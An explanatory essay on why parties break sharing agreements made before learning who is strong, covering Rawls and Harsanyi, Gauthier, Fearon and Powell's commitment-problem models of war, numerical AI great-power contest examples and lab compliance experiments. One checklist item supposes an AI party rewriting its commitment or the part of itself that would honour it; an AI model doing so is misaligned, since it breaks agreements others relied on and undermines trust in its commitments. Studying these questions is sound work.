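# Breaking fair agreements after learning one is strong: why it happens and what can prevent it

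## Agreements made before anyone knows who will be strong

Parties that do not yet know which of them will end up stronger can often all gain by agreeing in advance to share. Neighbours do this when they pay into a common fund before any house has burned down. Two states would do the same if they divided a resource before either knew which of them could seize it. Such agreements work as mutual insurance. But the party that turns out strong is the one that has to give something up, and by then it knows that it would do better without the agreement.

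The appendix to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals between parties that cannot tell which of them advanced AI will favour, gives a numerical example. One of two parties will hold 100 units of resources and the other 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. Each party's utility, a number that measures how much it values an outcome, is √r for r units, so 100 units have utility 10 and 25 units have utility 5. Without an agreement, each party's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to pool everything and split it equally, each gets 62.5 units whatever the outcome, with a utility of √62.5, or about 7.906, so both prefer the agreement.

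After the draw, the party with 100 units has utility 10 if it keeps them and 7.906 if it shares, so it would now prefer not to share.

Economists call the situation before the parties learn the outcome *ex ante* and the situation afterwards *ex post*. The reveal is the moment or period in which they learn the outcome. The strong party is the one the outcome favours, and the weak party is the other.

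### Where the gain comes from

Equal sharing creates no resources, so each party can expect 62.5 units on average with or without the agreement. The gain comes entirely from risk aversion, which means preferring a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. The square root function has this property because each further unit adds less utility than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, u(E[R]) > E[u(R)] for any such concave function u and any uncertain amount R, where E stands for the expected value. In the example, a guaranteed 56.25 units would be as good as the gamble, since √56.25 = 7.5, the gamble's expected utility. The agreement delivers 62.5, so it is worth 6.25 units to each party. Parties whose utility was proportional to their resources would gain nothing from it.

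The parties also have to make the agreement before the reveal. Afterwards the total is still 125, and any split that gives the weak party more than its 25 units leaves the strong party with less than its 100, so there is no longer a bargain over these units that both would accept. Forethought compares bargaining at that point to insuring a house against lightning after it has been struck.

Two parties can still reach an agreement when they know something about who will be strong, but the terms depend on how much each side knows. If the first party's chance of drawing 100 is p, its expected payoff without an agreement is 5 + 5p, and an equal split beats that only while p is below about 58%. The same holds for the other party, so both accept equal shares only when the odds are between roughly 42% and 58%. Outside that range, they need an unequal split. Higher stakes widen the range a great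 deal. In Forethought's second example, the winner of a contest between the United States and China controls 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each side's utility is the logarithm of what it holds. An even split then suits both sides for any odds between about 8% and 92%.

### The veil of ignorance in Harsanyi and Rawls

People who choose rules without knowing their own later position are choosing behind a "veil of ignorance." The phrase comes from moral philosophy, where two writers used the idea for different purposes.

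The economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from self-interest by imagining someone who knows everybody's desires and circumstances but not which of these people he or she is. Having no reason to think one position likelier than another, the chooser gives each of the n positions a probability of 1/n and maximises expected utility. This expected utility equals the society's average utility, so the selfish choice is also the utilitarian one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, called the outcome "a highly satisfactory theory of morality". Critics have asked whether it is utilitarian unless one already assumes that different people's utilities can be compared.

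In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls sought principles for a society's basic institutions that bargaining power would not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates why with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know their wealth and sex and could rationally agree to a state in which only propertied men vote. Rawls's parties do not know their wealth, sex, class, talents, religion or aims in life, and they have no basis for estimating the odds. No party then has a "threat advantage" over another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. Rawls argued that they would first choose equal basic liberties, and would then allow economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst-off.

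The two conclusions differ because Harsanyi's parties maximise expected utility, while Rawls's use maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose, in a variation on the draw, that sharing wasted 15 of the 125 units, so that each party got 55. The utility of 55 units is 7.416, below the expected utility of 7.5 without sharing, so Harsanyi's parties would refuse to share. Parties using maximin would still share, because the worst-off party would get 55 units instead of 25. This example shows only how the rules differ, since Rawls applied maximin to principles for a whole society, and to rights and opportunities as well as income. Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions, and Rawls himself gave an example in which someone must choose between a gamble that yields 0 or n and one that yields 1/n or 1. Under maximin, they would choose the second however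 large n is. Rawls replied that choosing a society's principles is unlike such gambles, because the choice is made once and for ever, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could live with.

In the original draw the two rules agree on equal shares, so the example holds whichever rule is right. It matters more that the veil in a real agreement is partial and temporary. The two parties know who they are, what they want and what the odds are, and they will later learn the one fact they lack. Rawls did require his parties, when choosing principles, to consider whether they could live up to them afterwards, but neither he nor Harsanyi was describing a deal that someone must honour on a particular day, knowing exactly what they give up by doing so.

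### What is inconsistent over time

The reveal changes the strong party's information but not its preferences. It still values r units at √r, but the probability that it holds the 100 units has risen from one half to one. The agreement would have benefited it if it had drawn 25 units, because the other party would then have paid. Now the agreement only requires it to pay, like a householder whose house never burned and who is billed for the premium at the end of the year. Ordinary insurers avoid this problem by collecting premiums in advance. Here the strong party pays out of resources that it did not have when it agreed, and, as Forethought remarks of deals over future income, escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet.

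An agreement is time-inconsistent for a party if the party prefers keeping it to having no agreement before learning who will be strong, but prefers breaking it to keeping it after learning that it is the strong one, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

People often change what they do after learning something new without being inconsistent. Someone who plans a picnic but stays home when it rains was following the plan "picnic if dry" all along. Similarly, the best plan here for one party by itself is "share if weak, keep everything if strong". The table gives a party's expected utility before the draw for each combination of policies, where a party that "shares" will split equally if it turns out strong.

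| | The other party shares | The other party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This party shares | 7.906 | 6.453 |
| This party keeps | 8.953 | 7.5 |

Each party does better by keeping what it has than by sharing, whatever the other does. But the other party faces the same payoffs and will not promise to share with someone who announces that he will keep everything. Each therefore has to promise to share if strong in order to get the same promise in return. The inconsistency arises because the strong party is called on to share after learning that it will never need the other's promise.

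The same problem arises in public policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one given everything already done, assuming later choices will follow the same principle. They show that the consistent policy is often not the best one. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to build dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses. If the government could credibly refuse to build dams, there would be neither houses nor dams. By the same definition, "keep what you draw" is the consistent policy in the running example, and it yields 7.5, while the inconsistent policy yields 7.906. The flood plain example involves no chance, and refusing the dams helps through what people were led to expect before they built.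 In the draw, the plan would have helped in an outcome that did not happen. In both cases, the benefit is no longer ahead of whoever must carry out the plan. Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure is "not due to myopia". Their policymaker considers the whole future and still goes wrong, because no mechanism makes later policymakers count the effect of their policy on earlier decisions.

Myopia produces a different kind of reversal, which is easy to confuse with this one. Game theorists describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Weisstein, in *Repeated Game*, writes it as δ, so a payoff t periods away counts for δ to the power t times its face value. A constant discount factor never reverses a choice between two dated rewards, because both gain weight in the same proportion as they come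 nearer. But people often discount most steeply close to the present. For example, someone who gives half weight to any reward that is not immediate would prefer 12 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days, because both are halved. After 30 days, she would compare an immediate 10 with a 12 that counts for only 6, and take the 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who always plans to start saving for retirement after one more small indulgence.

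Such a saver soon regrets what she did, but a strong party that breaks its agreement may never regret it. Even a perfectly patient party would face the same temptation, so advising it to take the long view won't help unless the breach is eventually punished.

The strong party may well say that it regrets having signed. Forethought distinguishes two things this could mean. The party may be worse off in hindsight, as somebody is after every wager or insurance contract, and both sides knew this when they signed. Or its reasoning may have been flawed even given what it could have known at the time, for instance if it signed away resources without understanding what they were worth. Only the second is a complaint against the agreement itself. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and a strong party that wants to escape the agreement has every reason to present the first as the second.

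### Agreeing and complying

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, distinguished which agreement rational parties would accept from whether they would then comply with it. His example is a group of factories that all discharge waste into the air. They would all be better off if they all stopped, but each would do best if the others stopped while it continued. The situation in the table above has the same structure.

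Gauthier proposed a definite rule for the first question. Each party measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and rational bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. In the draw, the most one party could get without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement is 68.75 units for certain, worth 8.292. Equal sharing gives it 7.906, so it concedes about 49% of its possible gain of 0.792. The other party concedes the same fraction, and any unequal split would make one of them concede more, so the rule picks equal shares. But it doesn't give the strong party a reason to hand over 37.5 units after the reveal.

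For the second question, Gauthier turned to David Hume's "sensible knave", who keeps to honesty as a general rule and takes advantage of all the exceptions. Hume admitted that he could find no answer likely to satisfy such a man. Gauthier argued that because it is advantageous to make the bargain, it is advantageous to be able to expect that people will keep it, and therefore rational to keep it. The last step is weak because the strong party profits from others' *expecting* it to keep the bargain, and it already has that profit by the time strengths are revealed. Gauthier conceded that his conclusion requires changing the usual idea of rationality as maximising utility, so the dispute becomes one about how an agent ought to decide.

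Gauthier also considered a case in which strength is known before anyone bargains. He imagined an orderly Purple People who discover a starving Green People across the sea and could eliminate them without significant retaliation. One faction of the Purples reasons that they have nothing to gain from an agreement, so justice does not apply. Gauthier thought this wrong but admitted that nothing in his theory of bargaining ruled it out. The Greens would have needed an agreement made before either people knew which would be stronger, and they would also have needed the Purples to keep it.

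### Actual agreements, hypothetical ones, and principles adopted alone

In an actual agreement, such as a treaty or an insurance pool, another party has made a promise in return. That party may have changed its plans in reliance on the agreement, and may be able to detect a breach and respond. Most of the known remedies require at least such a party.

Rawls's contract and Gauthier's bargains are hypothetical agreements, so nobody has promised anything. Gauthier said the question to ask about his bargains is "Would we agree?", not "Did we agree?". Philosophers dispute whether an agreement that never took place can bind anyone. In practice, the weak party has no signed agreement to cite, and the strong party breaks no promise if it keeps everything.

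A person can also adopt the principle alone. Rawls held that anyone can enter his original position at any time by reasoning as if without the forbidden information. Someone might do so and resolve to share if strong. If the other party makes no such resolution, that person's expected utility is 6.453, compared with 7.5 for having no agreement, as the table shows. The principle then cannot be justified as insurance, because the other party has not committed to share if their positions are reversed. The justification has to come from morality, or from some reason to believe that the other party is reasoning in the same way and will also resolve to share.

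### What to ask of an agreement

Someone who has to judge whether an agreement to share will survive the reveal, or to design one that will, needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. How large is the temptation, meaning the utility that the strong party gains after the reveal by breaking the agreement instead of keeping it?
2. How often do people, and language models, keep agreements of this sort when nobody enforces them?
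3. Would different terms, with a smaller payment or a larger share for the strong party, leave it willing to pay?
4. Will the parties deal with each other again, and will anyone still be able to punish a breach? An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every point without an outside enforcer. A decisive advantage, strength so great that no one can later punish its holder, takes the threat of punishment away.
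5. Once everyone knows who is strong, will the parties want to reopen the terms, or to waive a punishment that would hurt them all?
6. Is there a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breach or makes it costly, and who controls it?
7. Does the strong party decide case by case, or does it act on the policy that was best before the reveal even after learning which case it is in?
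8. If one of the parties is an AI, can it rewrite the commitment, or the part of itself that would honour it?

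## Measuring what the strong party gains by breaking the agreement

A strong party that cares only about its own payoff will keep an unenforced agreement only if breaking it costs at least as much as it brings in. The parties can estimate what it brings in before they sign:

1. List the possible outcomes of the reveal and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, find what each party gets if both keep the agreement.
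3. For each outcome, find what each party gets if it breaks the agreement, after subtracting whatever the breach itself costs, such as the damage from a fight.
4. Subtract the payoff from keeping from the payoff from breaking. A positive difference is that party's temptation in that outcome.

In the draw of 100 and 25 units, the strong party gets 7.906 by keeping the agreement and 10 by breaking it, so its temptation is about 2.094. The weak party gets 7.906 with the agreement and 5 without it, so it has no temptation to break it. The ex ante gain, which made the agreement attractive before the draw, is 7.906 − 7.5, or about 0.406, so the strong party's temptation is about five times as large as that gain.

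Before the draw, each party has a 50% chance of receiving protection worth 2.906 (7.906 − 5) and a 50% chance of giving up 2.094. Its expected gain from the agreement is therefore 0.5 × 2.906 − 0.5 × 2.094 = 0.406.

After the reveal, the strong party will break the agreement if it would lose less by doing so than the 37.5 units it would otherwise hand over. Before the reveal, the ex ante gain limits how much each party would give up for an arrangement that makes breach unattractive. In the draw, that limit is 6.25 units each.

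The estimate has to use the payoffs that the parties will face after the reveal, which can differ greatly from today's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. It describes two ways this reassurance can fail, both of which would also distort an estimate of the temptation to break an agreement. In a "power shift", AI makes the state so much richer that a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial to it. In a "type shift", the state's aims change because new people come to office or because dominance has come within reach, so an estimate based on today's preferences may be too low.

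### Two great powers

The stakes are much higher in Forethought's contest between the United States and China, where the winner gets a decisive advantage and 10,000 units and the loser gets 1 unit. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of the units a country receives, so the winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0. If the United States wins with probability p, its expected utility from the contest is 4p and China's is 4(1 − p).

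A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a party would consider just as good, like the 56.25 units in the draw. For the United States it is the number of units whose logarithm is 4p, which is 10^(4p). At even odds this is 10², so each side would accept anything over 100 guaranteed units in place of a half chance of 10,000. Giving each of them 100 leaves 9,800 to divide as they like. In general, the surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received their certainty equivalents:

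S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The table shows how this changes as one side becomes stronger than the other. The last column is the utility the favoured side gains by accepting an even split instead of the contest.

| Favoured side's odds | Least it would accept | Surplus | Its gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 | 1.699 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 | 0.099 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,689 | −0.101 |
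| 99% | 9,120 | 879 | −0.261 |

Every row shows a surplus, so even when one side has a 99% chance of winning, some division would suit both sides better than the contest. But the favoured side prefers the contest to an even division once its chance of winning passes about 92.5%, because its expected utility from the contest, 4p, then exceeds 3.699, the utility of 5,000 units. A side that agreed to an even division at even odds and now puts its chances at 95% would therefore prefer the contest, even though nobody has won yet.

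Whether the favoured side withdraws at that point depends on what the agreement covers. If the agreement stops both sides from racing for the advantage, the favoured side does better to leave, because staying means giving up a contest it would probably win. If the race continues and the agreement only divides the winnings, the favoured side does better to wait, because the agreement still protects it in the 5% of cases where it loses, and it can break its promise after it has won.

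A side that has won gets 4 by keeping everything and 3.699 by sharing equally, so its temptation is 0.301. The ex ante gain at even odds is 3.699 − 2 = 1.699. The temptation is less than a fifth of the gain, whereas in the draw it was five times the gain. The main reason is that a loser without an agreement is left with almost nothing, so the agreement's protection is very valuable.

With logarithmic utility, any doubling is worth 0.301, and the winner would break the agreement even if doing so destroyed nearly half of the 10,000 units. However, the winner is much less willing to take risks than the strong party in the draw. A chance above 7.5% of being left with 1 unit would deter it from a breach, while the strong party in the draw would accept up to a 42% chance of ending up with 25 units.

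All of this assumes that the loser keeps almost nothing, which the political scientist James Fearon doubts. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A strike that disarmed a prepared opponent would need an enormous number of things to go right without a realistic test, and the opponent could respond to better missile defences by smuggling weapons into the attacker's cities. He points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

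Suppose, then, that the loser could keep 1,000 units and the winner took 9,000. At even odds, the contest would be worth 3,000 guaranteed units to each side instead of 100. The ex ante gain from an even split drops from 1.699 to 0.222. The temptation drops only from 0.301 to 0.255, so it now exceeds the gain. A side would prefer the contest once its chance of winning passed 73%. The figures are illustrative, since weapons that protect a country's territory may not win it a share of resources that nobody yet holds. But if Fearon is right, the great powers have less to gain from sharing than they would under Forethought's numbers, and an even split would be harder to sustain without some penalty for breach.

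### Attitudes to risk

A party that values every unit equally gains nothing from agreeing to an even split at even odds, since it expects about 5,000 units from the contest without an agreement. If it wins, breaking the agreement brings it another 5,000. More risk-averse parties gain more from sharing and have less reason to break their word afterwards. For an even split at even odds, the table divides the temptation to break the agreement by the ex ante gain from making it.

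| Utility of r units | Draw of 100 and 25 | Contest for 10,000 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | no gain | no gain |
| √r | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| log r | 2.1 | 0.18 |

Higher stakes help only if the parties are risk-averse. For a party with linear utility, raising the stakes just raises the temptation.

Such a party has a good reason to sign if it plans to cheat, so it may not reveal itself by refusing. If the other side would keep its promise, the cheat gets 10,000 units when it wins and 5,000 when it loses, or 7,500 on average, compared with 5,000 for staying out. Patell and Guest similarly argue that an aggressive state can feign restraint until it has the advantage and then break its promise. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a party is risk-averse.

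The party with linear utility may be no greedier than the other. Forethought suggests that people with impartial moral aims may value resources almost linearly, since the ten-thousandth unit can do nearly as much good as the first. By this calculation, they would have the strongest reason to break an even split, unless they also think it is wrong to break promises.

When the parties have different attitudes to risk, they can trade it, and each may then be tempted to break the agreement. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with equal probability. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they each receive 100, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they each receive 10. The agreement raises Annie's expected holdings from 55 to 66 units and Bob's expected utility from 1.5 to about 1.55.

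Bob is tempted to break the agreement when both are rich. His utility would be 2 if he paid nothing and is 1.845 if he pays, so his temptation is 0.155, about three times his ex ante gain. Annie is tempted when both are poor. She would have 10 units instead of 2, a temptation of 8 compared with an ex ante gain of 11. In both cases, neither party is stronger than the other. The procedure has to check every outcome for every party because the party with a reason to break the agreement is the one who has to pay, who may not be the one who came out ahead.

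### What waiting costs

Forethought argues that the surplus from a great-power agreement should be expected to shrink with time, whatever the odds are now. This includes cases where one side is already well ahead, even though the odds might move back towards even. Suppose the odds stand at 90% and next year's news will move them to either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 now. It would rise to 8,409 at 80% and fall to nothing at 100%, so its expected value next year is about 4,204.

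If both sides update rationally on the same information, the probability p they expect to assign tomorrow equals the one they assign today, because they have already taken any predictable change into account. In mathematical terms, p is a martingale. The surplus S(p) is concave, since its second derivative, −16 (ln 10)² [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))], is always negative. By Jensen's inequality, the expected surplus tomorrow therefore cannot exceed the surplus today.

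The favoured side may still want to wait. Suppose the two sides would split the surplus evenly whenever they made a deal. At 90%, the favoured side would get 6,989 units today. If it waited, it would get either 5,789 or the full 10,000, a gamble it values at 7,609. The trailing side would get 3,011 today. If it waited, it would get either 4,211 or 1, a gamble it values at only 65. But if the trailing side settles for 2,300 today, the favoured side gets 7,700, and both do better than by waiting. So the party that expects to be weak should press for an early agreement, and it may have to accept worse terms to get one.

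This conclusion assumes that both sides agree on the odds, and that the amounts at stake and the sides' attitudes to risk stay fixed. If each side believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units and no deal is possible, so waiting could help by showing that one of them is wrong. Waiting could also help if the parties were going to learn what the resources are worth to them or find better ways to enforce an agreement. An early agreement delivers none of the surplus if the winner breaks it.

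### Attacking before the other side grows strong

A party that expects to become weak, and doubts that the other will keep its promises, may also use its strength while it still has it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that war destroys resources and both sides would always prefer some settlement. One of his answers is that the settlement may require a promise that a rising state will not want to keep.

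In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period. War costs the declining state c, and δ is the discount factor.

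From the second period on, the rising state will demand x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ), the share at which the other is just willing to accept instead of fighting. In the first period, the best it can do is to demand nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to the declining state, whereas attacking at once is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. Attacking is better if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 30% to 70%, δ is 0.9, and war costs each side 1. The left side of the inequality is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks. It expects 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6 from the war. If it waited, the rising state would demand 80% of everything from the second period on, and peace would be worth at most 2.8 to the declining state. The rising state expects only 2 from the war. Both states would do better under a permanent division that gave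 the declining state 65%, worth 6.5, and the rising state 35%, worth 3.5, but the rising state would abandon it once it had grown strong.

Fearon emphasises that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. The two states understand each other perfectly, so better communication would not prevent the war. The rising state might prevent it by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

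Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong reason to push harder there. Fearon claims only that this prospect probably made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Let V be the total value of what the states are dividing, and let M be what each could secure for itself by fighting. Bargaining breaks down if

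δM(rising, next period) − M(rising, now) > V − [M(rising, now) + M(declining, now)]

The left side measures how fast the rising state's position improves, and the right side is the value that fighting would waste. With the same odds and discount factor as before, V is 10. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the rising state could secure 2.4 by fighting now or 5.6 by fighting next period, and the declining state could secure 5.6 by fighting now. The left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2, so there is war.

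War requires a much larger shift in Powell's model than in Fearon's. With these numbers, a rise from 30% to 35% is enough in Fearon's model, while in Powell's the rising state's chance has to pass 61%. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands, and after the shift it keeps everything the two save by not fighting, whereas in Powell's example the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. A party that will still have some bargaining power when it is weak therefore has less reason to attack while it is strong.

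### Does the argument apply under a veil?

The states in these models know which of them is rising. In an earlier paper, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell allowed strength to change at random, and in that case the *expected* shift has to exceed the surplus. One of his examples is a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which a rich elite has lost power and finds a coup worthwhile only during an economic crisis. The elite stages the coup then because normal times will probably return, and its opponents could then break any promise of low taxes.

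Two equally matched parties behind an even veil, by contrast, don't expect to lose ground, because each has a 50% chance of becoming the strong one and would have a 50% chance of winning a fight today. Attacking now would be the same gamble as waiting, with the damage of war added, so neither has any reason to attack. Powell's condition guarantees conflict when it holds, but its failure here would not be enough on its own to guarantee peace. After the reveal, the strong party can keep what it has, and the weak party has to accept this.

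So breaking an agreement made under a veil need not destroy any resources, but the parties lose the insurance it provided. Fearon and Powell's results leave out this loss because their calculations assume risk-neutral states, to which insurance is worth nothing.

Their argument does apply while the reveal is under way, when one side sees it is falling behind but could still fight on reasonable terms. Suppose the trailing side in Forethought's contest has a 10% chance of winning it, but would have a 40% chance of winning a war fought now. The war would destroy half of the 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1 unit. The trailing side's expected utility is 0.4 from the contest and 0.4 × 3.699, or about 1.48, from war. If it expects the leader to break any agreement, it should attack.

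However, the trailing side needs little reassurance to change its mind. A guarantee of more than about 30 of the 10,000 units would be better for it than war. An unguaranteed promise of an even split would also be enough if the side thought it had at least a 33% chance of receiving its half.

This supports a point Patell and Guest make about real rivals, who may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Each doubt makes waiting look less dangerous, so the United States would not have to make its promise fully credible. Patell and Guest add that their proposed measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain of all three.

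Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems add a significant risk of war before any one state develops superintelligence. Powell, however, has suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain past wars this way, though he admits that realistic values for such simple models are hard to find. AI might shift power faster than differences in economic growth do.

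The danger of nuclear war also changes the calculation. If losing a war left the trailing side with 0.01 units instead of 1, attacking would be worth only 0.28, less than the 0.4 it expects from the contest, so it would not attack even without a promise. But the decision depends on what leaders believe. Kreps and colleagues' volume points out that a state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might strike first, even if the rival was incapable of doing so.

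## How often people and language models keep agreements that nobody enforces

People often keep an agreement that nobody enforces, even when they would gain by breaking it. In experiments where people agree on a division before learning their positions, between half and three quarters of those who could profit from breaking the agreement have kept it. Language models vary far more, from always doing exactly what they announced in some games to almost never doing so in others.

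### Sharing with a player who has no say

Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015), in *The social contract in the lab*, tested 332 students in Milan and Trento with a game for groups of four. Each group had 60 tokens worth €0.50 each. Three active players separately and anonymously asked for 15, 18 or 20 tokens each, and the fourth player received whatever remained, which was nothing if all three asked for 20. They played only once, so nobody could retaliate.

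In one treatment, each group voted on a rule before anyone knew who would be the fourth player. The rule could let the three active players take 15 tokens each and leave 15 for the fourth, take 18 each and leave 6, or take 20 each and leave nothing. The vote had to be unanimous, and a group that failed to agree within ten rounds would receive only a €3 attendance fee. The experimenters then assigned the roles at random. The rule was not binding, so the active players could still ask for any of the three amounts.

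As in the draw of 100 and 25 units, equal shares here remove risk without changing a player's average payoff. If everyone takes the maximum, a player has a 75% chance of 20 tokens and a 25% chance of nothing, which averages 15. The equal rule gives each player 15 for certain. The active players are the strong parties, and each can get 5 more tokens (€2.50) by breaking the rule. This is a third more than the agreed share, whereas the strong party in the draw would get 60% more.

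All 69 groups that voted reached an agreement, and 63 chose equal shares. In the treatment just described, 27 of the 54 active players kept to their group's rule. About 46% asked for 15 tokens and 37% for 20. Among players who had not voted on a rule, fewer than 5% asked for 15 and about 74% asked for 20.

The fourth player therefore got about 8 tokens on average, compared with about 2 without an agreement and 15 if everyone had kept to equal shares. The gain from the agreement was a little under half of what it would have been if everyone had kept it.

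After choosing, the players reported what they thought the others would ask for, what they thought the others expected them to ask for, and what they thought the others considered right. Players who expected the others to comply were much more likely to comply themselves. When players expected the others to act against their own view of what was right, they tended to follow the action they expected. Beliefs about what the others considered right made no measurable difference. Once Faillo and colleagues took expectations into account, the vote had no further effect on what players asked for. This suggests that the agreement worked by changing what people expected of each other.

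Self-interest cannot explain this pattern, because active players got what they asked for whatever the others did. Part of the pattern may be excuse-making, since someone who has just taken 20 tokens has a reason to say that others would too. The researchers tested for this and found no sign that people's choices influenced the beliefs they stated. But the test depends on statistical assumptions, and asking people about their beliefs before they chose would have been a more direct check.

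In two further treatments, the experimenters tested whether it mattered who had taken part in the vote. After the voting, they moved one active player from each group into another group and told the newcomer the new group's rule. Compliance was 39% when the existing members did not know which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen, and 44% when they did. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people comply when they know the others took part in the same agreement, and that having agreed to the same rule elsewhere is not enough.

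Their regressions support this, since players in the reshuffled groups were less likely to expect compliance. However, the difference in behaviour is small. Across both reshuffled treatments, 64 of 153 players (42%) complied, compared with 50% in the intact groups, and with so few players, chance would often produce a gap that large. If the effect is real, it matters for any agreement whose signatories may leave office before the reveal, because their successors will not have taken part.

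### Dividing money that two people earned

The players in that game divided money that the experimenters had given them. In *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues, 2016), players earned the money first. The players were 236 students in Granada who worked in pairs, earning €0.15 for each word they converted into numbers using a table. One member of each pair, chosen at random, had ten minutes for this and the other had six. Each then decided how to divide the pair's total earnings, with the option of taking everything, and a random draw determined whose decision counted.

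Subjects could name any percentage or pick one of five rules:

- Both get half.
- One person takes everything.
- Each keeps what he or she produced.
- Each keeps what he or she produced in the first six minutes, and they share the output of the extra four minutes equally.
- They divide the total in proportion to the number of words each coded per minute.

One group of pairs made no agreement. In the bargaining treatment, pairs had up to 13 rounds of proposals to agree on one of the five rules before they knew who would get ten minutes. In the chat treatment, pairs had five minutes of anonymous written discussion, without threats or offers of side payments. Again, the agreement was not binding, and each member of a pair that failed to reach one would have received only €3.

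In both treatments, about 58% of subjects agreed to share the output of the extra four minutes. Sharing this output removes most of the advantage of being given more time but still lets a faster worker earn more. If both work at the same speed, each gets half.

Overall, 60% of subjects kept to the rule they had agreed on. Among those who had agreed to share the extra output, 54% did so after bargaining and 68% after chatting. As in the exclusion of the fourth player, expectations seemed to explain the difference, which disappeared once the researchers accounted for what subjects expected of their partners.

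These rates combine the subjects who had ten minutes with those who had six, so they don't show how those with more time behaved. But everyone had to choose as if the final draw would put them in charge, and being in charge was worth more than four extra minutes of work. If both people worked equally fast, the one in charge could double their earnings by taking everything. Compliance was still higher than in the four-player game, where the most anyone could gain was a third. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that temptation doesn't matter, but other things clearly matter too.

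Many of those who broke the agreement switched to a different principle of fairness. Of the subjects who abandoned the rule about the extra output, 37% chose to let each person keep what they had produced. If both worked equally fast, that would give the one with ten minutes 62.5% of the total. Another 26% chose an equal split, which may have given the partner as much as the agreement did, or only slightly less. The rate of 60% therefore probably understates how many were willing to give their partner about what they had promised. A strong party in a real dispute may likewise prefer arguing for a different standard of fairness to taking everything openly.

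### High compliance without any effect

A high rate of compliance does not prove that the agreement changed anybody's behaviour. *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* (Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo, 2021) describes a game in which groups of three represented successive generations. A group started with €21, and each member could withdraw up to €7. If the group left at least €6, the experimenters refilled the pot for the next group. Otherwise, all later groups got only their attendance fee.

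Before learning their place in the chain, 20 groups voted on whether to keep it going or end it. Keeping it going required each member to take no more than €5. Eighteen groups voted to keep it going. A player who broke this promise gained €2.

Only 24 players got to make a withdrawal, because the chains ended early. Klaser and colleagues count 19 of them (about 80%) as complying. The 19 include a group of three who had agreed to end the chain and then did so, taking €7 each. Of the 21 players whose groups had promised restraint, 16 (76%) kept the promise.

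About 70% of players took €5 or less whether or not they had made an agreement. The average withdrawal was €5.50 with an agreement and €5.30 without one. No chain got past its second generation, with or without an agreement. A single player who took €7 could end a chain unless the others took less than their share to make up for it. If three people each independently have a 76% chance of keeping a promise, all three keep it only 44% of the time.

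Klaser and colleagues suggest that the agreement may have failed because the later generations it was meant to protect had no part in it. The members of a group promised one another how they would treat strangers. However, Klaser and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Wolf and Dron in which everyone affected took part in the agreement. Five players agreed on how to share a pot before learning the order in which they would take from it. Those who came early still exploited their position, and the division was no fairer than among players who had not communicated. Klaser and colleagues criticise that design as a test of Rawls's theory, in which only contemporaries make the agreement, but it is closer to the situation of two parties insuring each other.

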